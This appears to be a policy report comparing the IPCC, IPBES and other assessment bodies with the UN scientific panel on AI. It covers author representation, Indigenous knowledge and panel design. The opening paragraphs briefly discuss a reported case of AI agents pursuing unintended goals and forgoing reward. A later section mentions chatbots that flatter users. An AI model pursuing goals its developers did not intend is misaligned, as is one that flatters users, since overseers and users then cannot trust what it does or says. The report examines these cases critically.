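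Fact and interpretation are harder to separate. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the brief presents a failure of corporate oversight as a problem with the model. They quote its statement that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the group's benefit. The panel had explained that it used words such as "goal" and "try" only as shorthand for behaviour, but "willingly" implies a motive. Records can show what the agents did and wrote, but their motives have to be inferred. The panel should have graded its confidence in that inference separately, as Tucker and colleagues had urged it in July to do for its findings generally.

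Their larger complaint is less convincing. The panel's press release presents overlooked cybersecurity practices as the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" before it turns to training. OpenAI could be at fault for weak safeguards and could also have trained agents that pursue the wrong goals. Governments need to know whether both are true, because better security alone would not fix the training.

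Questions about conflicts of interest soon followed, as they had after H1N1. On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties do not show that the brief is wrong. The UN had named the panel's members from the start, unlike WHO in 2009, but published declarations of interest would have let readers judge the ties before the brief came out.

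The panel can do only part of what WHO does in an emergency. It describes itself as an "early-warning system", but nobody has the authority to declare an international AI emergency, and the panel offers governments options instead of recommendations. Living guidelines also worked because hospitals in many countries kept producing new trials. The panel will have little to add to an updated brief unless OpenAI, Hugging Face or an investigator releases more information. Governments have to notify WHO of dangerous outbreaks, but neither they nor AI companies have a similar duty to the panel. Until they have one, the panel could list in each version the questions it cannot answer and who holds the records needed to answer them.

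## Representation: North–South imbalance among authors

When a panel publishes its members' names, outsiders can check which countries they come from as well as who pays them. Developing countries disagreed over whether to accept the IPCC's first report in 1990, according to *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025). The IPCC's first chair, Bert Bolin, asked, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" He explained that many countries did not trust assessments that their own scientists and policymakers had not taken part in.

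A panel may be representative because it appoints people from many countries, because they have a real say in the text, or because the text draws on research from many countries. It may achieve only one of these. For example, a scientist from Malawi might be appointed to a chapter team but miss half its online meetings because of a poor connection, and find that Europeans wrote most of the available studies of Malawian farming.

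### Who gets a seat

The news website Carbon Brief counts IPCC authors by the country where they work. Its article *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* covers the first six assessments, and *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) adds the authors chosen for the seventh. Carbon Brief's *IPCC’s special report on cities is its first with majority women authorship* covers a shorter report. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, made a separate count by region.

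| Reports | What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment, 1990 | About 100 authors, by workplace | Under 20% in the global south |
| Several recent reports, as of 2023 | Authors, by region | 42% from Europe, 19% from North America and the Caribbean, and under a third from Africa, Asia and Latin America combined |
| Cities report, due in 2027 | 97 authors, by workplace | 40% in the global south |
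| Seventh assessment, due by 2029 | More than 660 authors, by workplace | 42% in the global south |
| Seventh assessment | The same authors, by citizenship | 50% from the global south |

Carbon Brief defines the "global south" to include all of Asia except Japan, so the category includes authors in Saudi Arabia and South Korea as well as Nepal. A rising share of global south authors does not necessarily mean more authors from poor countries.

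The gap between 42% and 50% is due to scientists who work abroad. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. These 28 may know their home countries well, but they also have access to British libraries and earn British salaries. Counting by workplace can also mislead in the other direction, because 13 authors work at Saudi institutions and only five are Saudi citizens.

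The largest gap relative to population is in Asia. Tandon counts 29 authors working in China and 29 with Indian citizenship. The two countries have more than a third of the world's people but supply less than a tenth of the authors. Europe has more than 200 authors and Africa about 70. A panel assesses evidence rather than voting, so it need not match population exactly, but these differences are large.

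Governments are partly responsible, because most nominations pass through an official in each country called the focal point. For the IPCC's fourth assessment, only half of the focal points in developing countries nominated anyone, compared with over 90% of those in developed countries. Some scientists from developing countries also complained that their focal point did not know who the relevant experts were, or chose people for political reasons. As a result, some were nominated through an international organisation or a richer country's focal point instead.

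### Who shapes the text

The IPCC formally divides its leading posts equally between developed and developing countries. Each working group has one co-chair from each, and each chapter is run by two coordinating lead authors paired in the same way. But each working group also has a technical support unit, a staff of five to ten who organise meetings, issue guidance and manage drafts. The developed country's government has usually paid for the unit and housed it at its co-chair's institution. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this let the scientific outlook and research networks of the developed country's co-chair dominate the report. More recently, there has been a stronger effort to have the developing country's government provide staff as well.

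Authors are unpaid, but coordinating lead authors from rich countries often get support from their government or university, sometimes including a research assistant to compile literature. Those from developing countries frequently have to compile it themselves. Some authors from developing countries drop out as the workload grows, but their names stay on the chapter, so counts of appointed authors overstate how many people from these countries did the writing.

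The pandemic worsened the imbalance by moving meetings online, where some authors with poor connections could not take part. In Eco-Business' *Climate science struggles with ‘blind spots’ in developing nations*, Debra Roberts, the South African co-chair of the working group on climate impacts, also mentions language barriers. Authors negotiate wording in English, which favours native speakers.

Even authors who take a full part may not bring a different point of view. Corbera and three colleagues, including Hughes, used authors' CVs to study the IPCC's 2014 report on mitigation, or limiting climate change, checking where the authors had trained and who had published with whom. More had trained in the United States and Britain than anywhere else, including many whom the IPCC listed under other countries. A small group regularly wrote papers together, and the researchers took this as a sign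 that the group had particular influence over how the report defined mitigation. They therefore doubted that appointing people from more countries would bring in as many new viewpoints as its supporters hoped. Co-authorship is only indirect evidence of influence, though, because it does not show whose views prevailed in chapter meetings.

The authors' disciplines also mattered. According to CIPS's *Whose Views?*, economists and engineers dominated the mitigation team, and a large exercise in modelling future emissions dominated the report. These models take years of funding and specialist staff, so research groups in a few countries build most of them. An author from elsewhere can criticise a model's assumptions about economic growth in Africa, but usually cannot run an alternative in time for the report.

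Governments also differ in how much they use their right to approve the summary. About 120 of the IPCC's 195 member governments attend a typical plenary, and only about 40 take an active part in its decisions. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia are among the most active, so the divide is partly between large and small countries. When a session overruns, delegates whose travel the IPCC has funded may have to fly home before it ends.

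Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied governments' comments on the draft summary of the latest mitigation report. They argue that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias the content of such reports. If they are right, a government whose country has few authors is at a disadvantage when it asks for changes.

### Whose research the authors cite

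Assessments depend on the existing literature, and poorer countries produce less of it. *Geographic and epistemic pluralism in the sources of evidence* analysed the references in IPBES's assessment of how people value nature. The assessment's experts had tried several ways of finding more varied sources, with some success, but most of the evidence was still academic work in English from Western Europe, Canada and the United States. The researchers who did the analysis had helped prepare the assessment, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its shortcomings.

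Cost is one reason for the imbalance. The Intercept (2022) reports that *Nature* charged about $11,000 to make an article free to read, roughly what scientists at many African institutions earn in a year. Scientists can avoid such fees by publishing behind a paywall, but then colleagues at poorer universities may be unable to read their work. IPCC authors have had this difficulty too. The physical science group arranged free journal access for its authors during the fourth assessment, but in the fifth some mitigation authors still had to ask teammates for copies. The IPCC set up a library for the sixth, but Hughes and colleagues report that authors still found it hard to use.

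Some of the local data an assessment needs do not exist until somebody in the country collects them. In 1990 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that India's rice fields emitted about 38 million tonnes of methane a year. About 50 Indian researchers then measured emissions at 17 sites and estimated the total at roughly four million tonnes. They attributed the difference to Indian soils and farming practices and to the method of scaling up from individual fields. Mahony (2014), in *The predictive state*, places this dispute in a long history of Indian challenges to foreign climate research. If the Indian researchers were right, even a fair assessment written before their measurements could have used a figure nine times too high.

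### Why India made little use of global assessments

Frank Biermann's study of India, *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*, gives several reasons why global environmental assessments had little influence there. Global environmental problems ranked low on the national agenda, India had little independent capacity to research them, and few experts from developing countries took part in the assessments. Biermann recommended involving more of these experts, paying more attention to poorer countries' social and economic conditions, and building up their research capacity. He preferred a continuing body that could adapt, such as the IPCC, to a one-time effort like the Global Biodiversity Assessment.

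This weakly supports Bolin's view that representation affects use. India had all these problems at once, so we can't tell from this one case how much each contributed. The cause may also run the other way, because Mahony notes that Biermann found the Indian government had little interest in involving more of its scientists. A government that does not care about an assessment may neither nominate authors nor read the result.

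Mahony's own study, based on 27 interviews in New Delhi in 2012, suggests another explanation, that India's main concern was fairness. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian campaign group, argued that the world should count emissions per person. They distinguished "survival" emissions, such as those from a villager's stove, from "luxury" emissions, such as those from a large American car. Per-person emissions became central to India's position in climate negotiations, and some observers thought the government cared much more about those negotiations than about the IPCC's reports. Adding Indian authors to the reports would not have settled the disagreement about who should pay.

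The Himalayan glacier error is a useful check on Biermann's explanation, because Indians held senior posts in the IPCC by then. Its chair, Pachauri, and one of the Asia chapter's coordinating lead authors were Indian. The journalist who broke the story told Mahony that Indian glaciologists had been murmuring that the claim was wrong but would not say so on the record, because the IPCC was "a very august body". Having Indians in senior posts did not make these specialists feel able to challenge the IPCC openly.

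Around the time of the controversy, India's environment minister set up a national network of scientists to assess climate change. This fits Biermann's point about research capacity better than his point about participation, since the government wanted assessments from its own scientists, not just more seats on an outside panel.

### What the remedies have achieved

The IPCC has tried to correct the imbalance since its early years. Hughes and colleagues reviewed these efforts for a proposed panel on antimicrobial resistance, which is microbes' ability to survive the drugs meant to kill them.

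| Remedy | What it provides | What remains unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum numbers | At least one author from a developing country on each chapter, and normally two or more | How much time and support each author has |
| Paired chairs | Equal formal rank | Staff, who have mostly worked for the richer country's co-chair |
| Trust fund | Travel to meetings for delegates and authors | Working time and help at home |
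| Chapter scientists, introduced in two working groups for the fifth assessment | Assistance for authors, and training and contacts for the assistants | Access to data and models |
| Briefings before plenaries | Guidance on the agenda and how to take part | The number of officials each country can spare |

Setting minimum numbers and funding travel have helped raise the share of authors from poorer countries, according to Hughes and colleagues. The size of the effect is hard to measure because the IPCC introduced several remedies during the same decades in which China, Brazil and others greatly expanded their research. There is also no good measure of whether the new authors have more influence. Yulia Yamineva, a legal scholar and one of the participants, warned that inclusive access arrangements "do not necessarily and automatically lead to inclusive participation".

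The evidence comes from Hughes's earlier work on the IPCC and from interviews and group discussions with 14 people, half of those invited. Participants included IPCC staff, authors and scholars who had studied the organisation for years. They were well placed to describe how the remedies work, but the sample probably misses scientists who dropped out or were never nominated.

### Do quotas cost expertise?

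A quota can make a panel pass over the person who knows the subject best. This is a real drawback in a field such as global climate modelling, where much of the expertise is in a few institutions. Governments may also trust a report less if they think its authors were chosen for their nationality.

Supporters of quotas usually reply that the standard measures of expertise partly reflect funding. IPCC staff check nominees' publications and institutions, and a scientist with a large grant and a famous employer will do better on both. Someone who has spent 20 years studying floods in Bangladesh may have fewer publications than a European modeller and still be the better author for a chapter on Asia. Quotas also sacrifice less expertise when there are many good candidates for each place.

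The study of authors' CVs complicates both arguments. If a panel fills its quota with people who trained at leading American and British universities, it probably loses little conventional expertise but gains fewer new perspectives. The sensible compromise is to vary the balance by subject. In the seventh assessment, the share of authors from the global south is highest in the group on climate impacts, where local knowledge matters most, and lowest in the group on physical science.

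### A balanced AI panel with concentrated evidence

The UN AI panel can have at most two members of any nationality, so its members must come from at least 20 countries, and the United States and China can have at most four seats between them. With so many applicants for each place, the UN could probably apply the limit without appointing weak candidates.

AI development is much more concentrated than the panel's membership. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Most countries also lack the computing power to train such models or test them at scale.

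The IPCC gains from local authors because every region has its own climate evidence, such as harvest records, that they can find and interpret. An AI panel can gain in the same way when it assesses effects on society. A member from Kenya may know of studies on how well chatbots answer medical questions in Swahili, and one from the Philippines may know what is happening to call-centre jobs. Local members don't have this advantage in assessing the abilities of unreleased models, because the evidence belongs to the developers. An academic in Paris depends on an American company for it nearly as much as one in Nairobi does.

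The pace of AI also makes equal participation harder. CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* describes how China, India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya resisted a faster timetable for the IPCC's seventh assessment, partly because it would limit participation by developing countries. As an oil exporter, Saudi Arabia may have had other reasons to want a delay, but Hughes and colleagues' findings about unpaid time and a lack of assistants support the argument about participation. The UN AI panel wrote its first report much faster than the proposed IPCC timetable and held nearly all its meetings online, the format that had shut out some IPCC authors.

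The panel could reduce these inequalities without slowing down much. It could pay for research assistants for members whose employers do not provide them, and rotate meeting times to suit different regions. It could publish the share of its references that comes from each region, which would show readers where its evidence is thin. Donors could also give members computing time to test released models in their own languages, as the IPCC's trust fund pays for flights.

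## Plural knowledge: IPBES and its stakeholders

Plural knowledge is evidence from outside academic science, mainly from Indigenous peoples and local communities, that an assessment body accepts if it meets the standards of the people who hold it. For example, a beekeeper who has worked in the same forest for 40 years may know which trees flower in a drought without having written it down. A panel that relies only on academic articles can miss this knowledge even if it recruits authors from every region.

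IPBES, the biodiversity platform, has built far more of its procedures around plural knowledge than the IPCC has. Using plural knowledge goes further than consultation, in which outsiders comment on a text experts wrote from their usual sources.

### Two vocabularies in one diagram

The governments that founded IPBES wanted a single diagram of how people and nature affect each other, to give authors from different disciplines a common framework. *Knowing like a global expert organization* (Borie, Mahony and colleagues, 2021) describes the argument that followed. An early draft used the term "ecosystem services", the benefits people get from ecosystems, such as clean water or pollinated crops. Supporters of the term thought it was the most practical way to interest policymakers in nature. Bolivia's delegation objected that it was Western and neoliberal and could turn nature into a commodity.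 The delegation proposed a diagram based on "Mother Earth" instead.

Each side thought the other's term was too political, and neither gave way, so the final diagram contains both, with ecosystem services in green and Mother Earth in blue. Its designers called it a Rosetta Stone, after the ancient slab that carries the same decree in three scripts. That comparison is too hopeful, because someone who values a river for the water it supplies and someone who regards it as a living relative may still disagree about whether to dam it. But the diagram did let people with either view work on the same reports.

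### How IPBES collects community knowledge

IPBES set out its rules in its *Approach to recognizing and working with indigenous and local knowledge* (2017). It wants communities to validate this knowledge within the system it comes from. For example, other reindeer herders would judge whether a herder reads the snow correctly. BES-Net (2024), a UN network that supports national assessments, likewise advises assessors to recognise the value of each knowledge system "in its own right".

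The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2026) describes the Multiple Evidence Base, a method developed alongside IPBES. People from each knowledge system present their evidence, explain it to the others and discuss where it agrees or conflicts. They then combine it without forcing it into one form, and apply the result.

IPBES involves communities at four stages of an assessment:

1. Communities help to choose the questions.
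2. Authors gather the evidence, which can include recorded songs, rituals and artwork as well as articles and maps.
3. Communities comment on the drafts.
4. IPBES shares the findings with them in a form they can use.

Much of the direct exchange between authors and community members happens in dialogue workshops. IPBES seeks free, prior and informed consent, meaning that people agree beforehand, without pressure and knowing how authors will use what they share. IPBES's *Report of the first Indigenous and local knowledge dialogue workshop* (2025), for an assessment of biodiversity monitoring, includes the consent document, so readers can check what participants agreed to.

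People who cannot join an author team for three years can supply a passage or a case study as contributing authors. In each assessment, a liaison group of authors is responsible for using community knowledge. A permanent task force supports this work. But under its terms of reference (IPBES, 2023), the platform's Bureau and its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which oversees the scientific work, review everything the task force produces.

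IPBES also restricts its authors to knowledge that somebody has recorded and others can look up, and requires them to rate their confidence in it as they do for other evidence. Authors who have a single record of a belief may call it inconclusive, even if elders have tested it for generations.

### From a workshop to the summary

IPBES published an assessment of pollinators in 2016. While drafting it, the authors met community members at a workshop in Panama in December 2014. The workshop recorded the knowledge of communities including the Ogiek, a beekeeping people from Kenya's forests. The authors combined such accounts with published studies and concluded that several traditional practices help pollinators. IUCN's *Biodiversity assessment reports on pollination and on scenarios and modelling launched* quotes Rosemary Hill, who helped to lead the writing, on examples such as growing a variety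 of crops and keeping varied habitats in landscapes and gardens.

*Summary for policymakers of the assessment report of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform* (Potts, Imperatriz-Fonseca and colleagues, 2016) lists these practices as a general finding, which no longer names particular communities or explains which plants they grow together. This makes the finding easier for a minister in another country to use, but a farmer cannot learn from it what to plant. IPBES acknowledges in its rules that this is difficult, because most of this knowledge is local and the platform works at regional and global scales. Readers can still use the summary's references to trace the finding back to the chapters.

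### The dispute over "ecosystem services"

IPBES later replaced "ecosystem services" with "nature's contributions to people" as its main term. Díaz, Pascual and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing nature's contributions to people*, gave two main reasons. First, they argued that culture shapes every link between people and nature, whereas the older approach put it in a category of its own. To a fishing community, for instance, a salmon may be food, income and part of a ceremony, and an analyst who counts it only as food will miss the rest. Second, they wanted to give Indigenous and local knowledge a larger role. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A breeze of perspectives in a stormy debate* (2018), they thought the traditional concept relied too much on natural science and economics.

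Leon Braat, who edited the journal *Ecosystem Services*, replied there with *Five reasons why the Science publication … would not have been accepted* (2018). The journal had published more than 650 papers in six years, over half of them on social aspects, but Díaz and colleagues cited only four of them among 216 references. Braat also pointed out that they gave no evidence that governments would be more likely to act on the new approach. Maes, Burkhard and Geneletti (2018), in *Ecosystem services are inclusive and deliver multiple values*, agreed that the existing concept was broad enough. Governments had already written it into their policies, so a new term might confuse officials who had just learned the old one.

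Braat was defending his own journal, but his figures show that the field was less narrow than Díaz and colleagues had claimed. But he could point to only "a small but increasing number" of papers on Indigenous knowledge, which supports their second reason.

### Views from nowhere and everywhere

Borie and colleagues use this history to compare IPBES with the IPCC. They argue that the IPCC offers a "view from nowhere", a single global picture based on mathematical models. IPBES aims for a "view from everywhere", assembled from knowledge of many places.

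| | IPCC | IPBES |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | An unstated picture of the Earth as a physical system, with average temperature as the main measure | A published diagram with two vocabularies and no single measure |
| Scenarios | Start from the present and explore where different trends could lead | Start from futures people want and work back to the policies needed |
| Disagreement | One agreed statement, while disputes continue outside | An attempt to fit opposing views into the agreed text |

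Borie and colleagues conclude that IPBES and the IPCC both really offer "views from somewhere", because powerful participants influence what each body accepts as knowledge. They draw on nearly 90 interviews and their own experience of both bodies. They watched IPBES's plenary sessions, but the IPCC refused them permission to observe, so their account of the IPCC's negotiations is less direct.

Some of the contrast between IPBES and the IPCC comes from their subjects. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a global average is informative, but no single number represents the state of all species. The contrast may also be fading, since the IPCC (2026) held a workshop in Reading, England, in February on how to engage "diverse knowledge systems".

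### Company scientists and the pollinator assessment

IPBES's openness to stakeholders also let companies take part. Two of the 62 experts it named for the pollinator assessment worked for Syngenta and Bayer. Both companies made neonicotinoids, insecticides that many scientists suspected of harming bees. Critics called this a conflict of interest that could damage the platform's credibility. IPBES lists Christian Maus of Bayer as a lead author, apparently nominated by CropLife International, a pesticide industry association.

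In *Pollinator assessment*, Larigauderie (2015) answered the critics in *Nature* on behalf of IPBES, which kept Maus on its list. Team authorship, outside review and government approval gave some protection. The summary by Potts and colleagues does not list Maus as an author.

Their summary reported that neonicotinoids harm pollinators in controlled experiments, but that the few field studies disagreed and the long-term effects on populations were unresolved. A manufacturer would have welcomed the second half, but it also fairly described the field studies at the time, so the wording cannot show whether the company scientists had any influence. Two years later the European Union banned outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, after its food safety regulator confirmed risks to bees.

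A beekeeper and a Bayer toxicologist may both know things that academics do not, but the toxicologist's employer sells the product under assessment. IPBES could have taken evidence from both without making the toxicologist an author.

### What inclusion costs, and whether it helps

Athayde, Cariño and colleagues (2023) surveyed 16 community members and 18 authors for *Review of the inclusion of Indigenous and local knowledge in IPBES functions*. The pollinator assessment held one workshop, but the two assessments that IPBES completed in 2022 held three each, included discussions during scoping and issued a public call for contributions.

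Authors rated the workshops as highly effective, but the extra work fell on a few people. Most chapters had only a handful of authors working on community knowledge, and these authors often had to defend their methods to colleagues. They could not deal properly with all the contributions, and much of the material was not in English.

Community members often have no employer who will give them time for the work. IPBES also does not pay travel costs for experts from the UN's Western group of countries, which leaves out Māori from New Zealand and Sámi from Norway.

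The reports now pay more attention to communities. The summary on pollinators contained 28 sentences specifically about these communities or their knowledge, and the 2022 summary on the use of wild species contained 105. The second was longer, but the rate still rose from about 2.2 to 5.5 sentences per thousand words. Workshops may not be the main reason for the increase. An assessment of land degradation held none, yet its summary had 25 such sentences, and a report on wild species would naturally discuss communities that hunt and gather.

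There is less evidence that inclusion makes governments act. The community members thought IPBES's assessments had a "notable impact" on communities, funders and scientists, but only "some impact" on governments and businesses. The respondents had taken part, and IPBES's own task force ran the survey, so both had reason to be generous. The pollinator assessment led governments to make conservation commitments, but the value of pollinated crops could explain that even if plural knowledge had no effect. Borie and colleagues found no evidence that IPBES's pluralism makes it less effective than the IPCC, but they did not measure the effects of either.

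### Who is missing from the UN panel's definition of AI

AI has its own framing dispute, in which the wording of definitions affects whom governments hold responsible. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the UN AI panel's definition with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's 2024 law still describes AI as "designed". The UN panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives.

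Salvaggio calls this "the system from nowhere". He objects, for example, to the panel's statement that chatbots "developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users. In his account, companies strengthened the habit by training models on people's ratings, and then chose to release the models. A government that accepts his account instead of the panel's may regulate the companies rather than fund research on sycophancy.

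He is right that the wording matters, but his explanation for it is less convincing. He attributes it partly to Bengio's concern with catastrophic risk, although the OECD had removed "human-defined" before the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI existed. He also complains that the panel barely mentions the people who label training data. The panel does list data annotation in its evidence gaps, but only as part of a supply chain that needs more study. Naming the developers also does not rule out behaviour they did not expect, because a company can cause something without intending it.

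The panel could follow IPBES and give both descriptions. "The model flatters users" could appear beside "the company trained it on ratings that reward flattery". This should be easier than reconciling "Mother Earth" with "ecosystem services", because both sentences can be true in the same sense.

### What workers and users know

IPBES's approach works best when people have long experience of something that scientists seldom see, and can check one another's claims. People who use AI often have such experience. The UN panel cites a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A nurse who speaks Tigrinya would notice the error at once, and her colleagues could confirm it, but a laboratory with no Tigrinya speakers might never notice it.

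Johnson (2026) quotes panel member Sonia Livingstone in *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* on a harm that laboratory tests could not have measured. Across 11 countries in the global South, up to one child per classroom reported that someone had used AI to make sexually explicit fakes of them. Reports like these are evidence from affected people, but they would be plural knowledge in IPBES's sense only if young people and their organisations also helped choose the questions and interpret the answers.

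Users generally know what happened to them better than why it happened, and they may have used a particular model for only a few months. Content moderators and data labellers may understand more, but their contracts can forbid them to talk about it. Few of these people can say what an unreleased model can do. Labellers may know something about it, because they may rate its answers before release, but each sees only a small part of its behaviour.

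The UN panel has promised consultations and close engagement with "the scientific community", but it has not set out a way for workers or users to contribute evidence. Its planned brief on AI and child safety would be a good place to start collecting it. One workshop with young people, parents and moderators, held with their consent before drafting begins, would take far less time than IPBES's three workshops.

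## Does AI need its own IPCC? The argument and its premises

Many supporters of an international AI panel had the IPCC in mind, although the panel that the UN created has no meeting of governments to approve its reports. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments need an agreed account of the facts before they can act together.
2. The IPCC provides one for climate change.
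3. AI resembles climate change in the respects that make the IPCC useful.
4. AI therefore needs a similar body.

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a researcher at United Nations University, states the first premise without qualification in Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, calling global technical consensus a "necessary prerequisite" for any worldwide commitment to protect people from AI. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* likens the UN AI panel to the IPCC, in that both provide a foundation for governance without prescribing policy.

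Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that shared scientific understanding was a precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, although it did not guarantee cooperation. They also value the process of reaching agreement itself. Officials who argue over a report's wording go on to attend other negotiations and make policy at home, bringing with them an account they helped to write. A report by scientists alone might be just as accurate, but governments would have less of a stake in it.

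### Do governments have to agree on the facts first?

Governments often act before scientists agree. They adopted the Montreal Protocol while researchers were still debating what had caused the ozone hole, and the EU passed its AI law in 2024, before either international AI body had published a full report. Even Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, concedes in a footnote that governments can set important policy without consulting scientists.

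The Montreal negotiators did have much of what they needed, though. Scientists already knew how chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone, and the 1985 assessment had explained this to governments. This supports a weaker premise, that some agreement on the facts makes joint action easier. The radiation example does not support a stronger one, because nobody can show that the 1963 test ban would have failed without UNSCEAR. Bommasani's position is close to the weaker premise. He accepts that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, and concludes that researchers should pursue them aggressively so that governments do not have to act without them.

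Governments may also agree on the facts but disagree about priorities. Bommasani contrasts two speeches by American vice presidents at AI summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris wanted governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In February 2025 J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The first full International AI Safety Report had come out the month before, but the message changed because of a new president rather than new evidence. A panel cannot settle disagreements about priorities, but it can make it harder for governments to present them as doubts about the science.

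### How well does the IPCC do the job?

An IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, which would be a bigger problem for AI policy than it is for climate policy. Governments can also delay a report without disputing its contents. At a series of plenary sessions in 2024 and 2025, they failed to agree on when the IPCC should finish its seventh assessment. Many wanted it in time for 2028, when countries are due to review their progress under the Paris climate agreement, but others, including China and India, resisted. The IPCC has still appointed its authors, so the dispute has not stopped the work, but the report could miss the 2028 review, where it would be most useful.

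Consensus also tends to favour cautious statements. The 2022 article *Global action on antimicrobial resistance* finds a conservative bias in the IPCC's reports, which are less likely to include new or relatively untested evidence. Bommasani adds that authors often concentrate on expected outcomes they can quantify, because they can agree on those, and may play down more extreme possibilities. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. An AI panel that published only what every member accepted might therefore have least to tell governments about their main worries. The UN AI panel has partly avoided this problem, because no member had to endorse every point in its first report.

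*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who liked how the IPCC compares climate models built by separate teams. But they noted that its need for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and they said its reports have understated the pace of climate change. This last criticism is hard to assess because the paper gives no figures and uses the upper range of model projections as its standard, which any middle estimate would fall below.

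It is uncertain how much influence the IPCC has had. Bommasani credits it with broad changes in international practice and ties its assessments to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Ruckert, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *Intergovernmental or fully independent?*, call the past decade's climate activism "unthinkable" without its evidence. The timing of reports and treaties is weak evidence of influence, because governments schedule assessments with negotiations in mind. Global emissions are higher now than when governments founded the IPCC in 1988, though they might have risen faster without it. Edwards and Goh (2025), in *What the Independent Panel for Evidence for Action Against AMR Can Learn*, warn that such panels are "not an elixir in themselves".

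The case for a narrower benefit is stronger. Once governments have approved an IPCC summary, they are not supposed to renegotiate its content in the UN climate talks, so delegates can argue about who should cut emissions without first arguing about whether the planet is warming.

### Is AI enough like climate change?

Climate scientists had understood in outline since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, so the IPCC mostly had to work out how much warming to expect, how soon and with what effects. AI researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as developers add computing power, but they have no comparable theory of which abilities will appear or how people will use them. Bommasani acknowledges that some experts expect AI to replace human labour entirely by 2027, while others see it as an important but normal technology.

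His reply is that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure the present. For example, researchers might settle which safety tests are valid, what they cost to run, and whether the computing power used to train a model should decide if it is regulated. This is a sensible programme, but it would produce a much more modest report than the IPCC's. A minister could learn from it which tests to trust, but not how dangerous AI will be in ten years.

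United Nations University traces panels of this kind to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that new ideas take hold only when scientists agree on what they mean. Kuhn's account could equally be a reason for patience, because he described scientists converging on an approach after it solved problems that other approaches could not, and a committee cannot arrange that in advance.

Another difference is that AI's makers keep changing it. People change the climate too, but the IPCC can account for this by calculating what would happen under different levels of emissions, because the physics connecting emissions to temperature stays the same. When a developer trains a model in a new way, the relationship between computing power, ability and danger may itself change. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues generally favoured revising risk estimates both on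 fixed dates and after important events, such as the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack. This would avoid updating too slowly in busy periods and repeating work when little has changed.

Companies' control of the evidence makes it even harder to copy the IPCC directly. Pouget and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries, such as government AI safety institutes, to collect companies' data, remove sensitive details and pass on the rest. The experts at the 2026 workshop preferred an intermediary independent of both government and industry, modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system, which arose because companies were reluctant to give data directly to regulators. An intermediary can protect a company's secrets but does not give the company a reason to hand over unfavourable results.

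Rivalry between states affects climate and AI assessment differently. A country that reveals its carbon dioxide emissions may face pressure to cut them, but it doesn't give its enemies a new weapon, as it might by revealing how well its best AI can break into computer networks. UNSCEAR is the obvious example of cooperation between military rivals, but Pouget and colleagues doubt that its model would work for AI. They argue that radiation science is fairly stable and that the committee avoids questions about economic benefits and safety standards. It also has only 31 member countries.

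Finally, climate change has one main cause and one widely used measure, the average temperature, while AI has neither. According to the Global Observatory article, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had catalogued about 1,600 risks from AI by September 2025, ranging from discrimination to environmental damage. Many governments are also more concerned about missing the benefits of AI than about the risks. When the interim International AI Safety Report came out in 2024, Ireland's representative objected that its tone was "excessively negative".

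A panel could divide the subject, as the IPCC does with its three working groups. But AI's risks and benefits vary by country. Fournier-Tombs suggests that places with little AI adoption face little AI risk. That is true of some risks, such as biased hiring software, but a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital in a country that hardly uses AI itself. A panel that let each country assess only its own AI systems would miss such dangers.

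### Designs that depart from the IPCC

These differences are better reasons for changing the IPCC's design than for giving up on joint assessment. Pouget and colleagues developed their plan from a workshop that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment held in July 2024. The Oxford group later advised the UN's negotiators directly in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a research conference, to take the lead.

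| Design | Who writes the report | What governments can do to the text | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouget and colleagues: UN report on AI in general | Scientists and officials together | Approve it, as in the IPCC | Every few years |
| Pouget and colleagues: separate report on advanced AI | Independent scientists | Nothing, though they might endorse the questions | At least yearly |
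| Morse and colleagues | A committee of 15 to 20 experts | Add footnotes of dissent, or change it by a two-thirds vote | Yearly |
| Bommasani | Researchers at NeurIPS | Nothing | Yearly, after discussions in between |
| UN AI panel, as created | Its 40 members | Nothing | Yearly, with briefs in between |

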